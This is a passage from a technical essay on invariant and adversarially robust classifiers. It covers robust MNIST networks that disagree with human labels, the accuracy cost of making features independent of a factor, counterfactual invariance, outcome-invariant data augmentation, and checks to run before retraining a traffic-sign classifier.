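| All pixels, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| All pixels, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

All five robust networks in the study agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did, for each kind of alteration. The samples are small (33% is seven of 21 digits). However, Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against increasingly large attacks, and agreement with people fell as the attacks grew.

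One network was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. Always repeating the original label would also score about 63%, because 37 of the digits had a new class. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, the network agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the original label even when the digit has changed.

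Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the test set may lack the images that would expose it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good indicator of an 8 and is robust to large pixel changes. A network can rely on this number and still score well, even though an 8 drawn with thin strokes has fewer bright pixels.

Training the robust networks on rotated and shifted digits as well as attacks made them agree with people more often. Rotations and shifts this small preserve the label, so training on them discourages the networks from relying on features such as the pixel count. But the networks trained against large attacks still did worse than the ordinary one.

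No simple measure of image distance can guarantee that nearby images have the same label. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the pixels by the same total amount as noise that a person can't see. They prove that a distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could correctly classify each new image by giving it the class of its nearest labelled neighbour.

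These experiments altered pixels, not discovered factors of variation. Training a classifier to ignore every change along a latent direction carries the same risk if some of those changes alter the class.

### The accuracy cost of independence

Even a direction that changes only the lighting can cause trouble if lighting is correlated with the class. Suppose 100 images are divided as follows:

| | Class A | Class B |
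|---|---|---|
| Dark | 40 | 10 |
| Bright | 10 | 40 |

A perfect classifier labels 80% of the dark images and 20% of the bright ones "A", so its labels contain information about brightness. A classifier whose features are independent of brightness must label the same percentage of each group "A". At 50%, it would label 25 images in each group "A" and make at least 15 mistakes in each, or 30 in total. No other percentage gives fewer mistakes, but a classifier that used only brightness would make 20.

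Independence doesn't ensure equal accuracy either. A classifier that predicts "A" for 20% of the images in each row can get every bright image right, but it must get at least 30 of the 50 dark ones wrong. If it does get every bright image right, its accuracy gap is at least 60 points, whereas the perfect classifier has a gap of zero.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the general rule for two classes and two groups. If a classifier's predictions are independent of the group, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' class shares. Here the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so at least one group has an error rate of 30% or more. The overall error rate can be much lower if one group is small. With 10 dark and 90 bright images and the same class shares, the classifier could make only six mistakes, all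 on dark images, and so be 94% accurate overall but 40% accurate on dark images.

The same limit applies to features. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, consider images that fully determine both the class Y and the factor A, each with two values. For features Z that are independent of A, they prove

max I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − Δ H(A),

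where H is entropy and Δ is the difference in class shares. The cross-entropy loss of any classifier that uses such features is therefore at least Δ H(A). In the example, that is 0.6 × ln 2, or about 0.416 nats, although a classifier with access to the whole image could reach zero.

The following features reach this limit:

| Feature value | Dark images | Bright images |
|---|---|---|
| "surely A" | 10 of class A | 10 of class A |
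| "surely B" | 10 of class B | 10 of class B |
| "unknown" | 30 of class A | 30 of class B |

Each value is equally common among dark and bright images, so the features contain no information about brightness. They identify the class of 40 images, but for the other 60 the classifier has to guess.

Requiring independence only within each class avoids this problem. The perfect classifier meets that requirement because it outputs "A" for every image of class A, dark or bright. But if all dark images belong to class A and all bright ones to class B, brightness doesn't vary within either class, so a classifier that uses only brightness also meets the requirement.

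Independence can also do harm when both groups have the same class shares. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each image is a single number. In one group, the numbers run from −1 to 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1. In the other, they run from 1 to 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1. Assigning class 1 to numbers between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies both groups correctly.

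Adding 1 to every number in the first group and subtracting 1 from every number in the second makes both groups run from 0 to 1, so the new feature is independent of the group. But a value of 0.7 now means class 1 in the first group and class 0 in the second. Whatever rule the classifier applies to this feature, its error rates in the two groups add up to 100%. Better features exist, since the class label itself is independent of the group, but requiring independence alone doesn't guide training toward them.

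*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that when class shares differ between groups, aligning the groups' features more closely raises the lower limit on their combined error.

### Why the factor and the label are associated

For traffic signs, where the label causes the image, Veitch and colleagues require independence within each class. If the image causes the label, the right kind of independence also depends on why the factor and the label are associated.

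In the attractiveness data that Dash and colleagues used, the image causes the label, because people looked at the portraits before judging them. Suppose one magazine supplied unusually bright portraits, and the readers who judged them were unusually generous. The magazine is then a common cause of the lighting and the label, which is called confounding. If instead the collectors kept dim portraits only when the judges liked them, the association between lighting and label comes from selection.

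| Causal direction | Source of the association | Independence implied by counterfactual invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes image | confounding, selection or both | within each class |
| Image causes label | confounding only | over all images |
| Image causes label | selection only, if the association is purely spurious | within each class |

A factor is purely spurious if, once its value is known, the parts of the image it doesn't affect contain all the image's information about the label.

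A counterfactually invariant classifier could still classify all 100 images in the earlier example correctly if they were traffic signs, but it would misclassify at least 30 if they were portraits with a confounded label.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on text with BERT, a pretrained language model. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews so that they carried information correlated with the rating. Reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so the label causes the input. The experiment measured the share of predictions that flipped when these words changed. Penalising dependence within each class reduced this share to 1.4%. Penalising overall dependence reduced it to 2.8% at best, and a penalty strong enough to help also lowered accuracy on the original data.

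The wrong penalty can do harm. In another experiment, the classifier predicted whether a product had the tag "Clothing", which again causes the text. The penalty on overall dependence made its predictions more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. In a third experiment, on pairs of sentences, the right penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group. But when it was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same answer and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

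Veitch and colleagues also found that the right penalty slightly lowered accuracy on data like the training data but raised it when the association had weakened or reversed after training. Their theory gives conditions under which the most accurate invariant classifier in training is also the most accurate invariant classifier in use. These conditions require the causal relations and the class shares to stay the same but allow the non-causal association to change.

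The most accurate invariant classifier may not be the most accurate classifier overall. If brighter lighting really makes people judge a portrait more attractive, a classifier invariant to lighting ignores evidence that is useful everywhere. The theory also assumes that the parts of the input unaffected by the factor are statistically independent of it. If the two share a common cause, the penalties discard more information than necessary.

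### Augmentations that leave the outcome unchanged

Adding altered images can weaken the association instead of penalising the classifier for using it. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, analyse when this works. In their model, the outcome is

Y = f(X) + ε(C) + N,

where X is the input, N is noise and C is a hidden cause that also affects X. Ordinary training confuses the effect of X with that of C. An augmentation g is outcome-invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x. Rotating a photograph of a cat or dog is an example, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down is not.

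Akbar and colleagues show that such an augmentation is equivalent to changing how the inputs were produced without changing how the outcomes were produced. It can reduce the bias from C if it changes the features through which C biases the model.

If each of the 100 images gets a copy with the opposite brightness and the same label, the enlarged dataset has 50 images of each class among the dark images and 50 of each among the bright ones. The difference in class shares is then zero, so independence from brightness no longer reduces accuracy on this dataset. But if changing the brightness also changes the true class in 10 of the copies, those 10 have the wrong label.

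Akbar and colleagues go further by using the augmentation's parameter, such as the angle of rotation, in the loss. They add a term that compares the outcome with the model's average prediction at each angle. With squared error, this term is smallest when that average is the same at every angle. They show that this approximates training on the most harmful version of the augmentation, much as AdvMix searches for the most harmful style. Their theory covers a linear model, and they also run simulations and tests on real data.

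All of this requires knowing in advance that f is invariant to the augmentation. People know from experience that a rotated cat is still a cat, but they don't yet know whether moving along a newly discovered direction in a generator's latent space preserves the label.

### Checks before retraining

To check that changing a discovered factor preserves the label, a developer can show people pairs of generated images that differ only in that factor and ask for the class of each image. If none of 300 randomly chosen pairs changes class, the true rate of change is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce this result only about 5% of the time. But 300 pairs spread over 43 traffic-sign classes give only about seven per class. If changing the factor altered the digit on 10% of the 30 km/h signs, a check with seven pairs would miss this 48% of the time. Signs that differ in a small detail,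 such as speed limits, therefore need more pairs than others.

The next check is whether the factor is correlated with the class in real photographs. For size or brightness, the developer can measure the factor and compare the class shares between bins. For a factor with no obvious measurement, InfoStyleGAN's auxiliary network Q could estimate C_i from each photograph, although Q was trained only on generated images. Suppose speed limits make up 70% of the small signs and 40% of the large ones. If the classifier's predictions had to be fully independent of size, its error rates for "speed limit or not" on small and large signs would add up to at least 30%. This is a reason to require independence only within each class, provided that every class includes both sizes.

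If the program draws C_i independently of the class, as Paul and Burlina's did, the generated images won't contain this correlation. A penalty may therefore seem harmless on generated images but reduce accuracy on photographs.

Whether to make a classifier invariant to a factor depends on where it will be used. In the example of the 100 images, a classifier that uses only brightness is 80% accurate if the association between brightness and class holds, 50% accurate if brightness becomes independent of the class, and 20% accurate if the association reverses. A classifier that ignores brightness and is 75% accurate on every group would be worse in the first case and better in the other two.

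Knowing the reason for the association helps to predict which case will apply. If authorities put up a certain sign only in tunnels, images of it will be dark wherever the car drives, and brightness remains useful evidence. If the sign is dark in the training data only because the camera crew filmed it at dusk, a classifier that relies on brightness may fail at noon.
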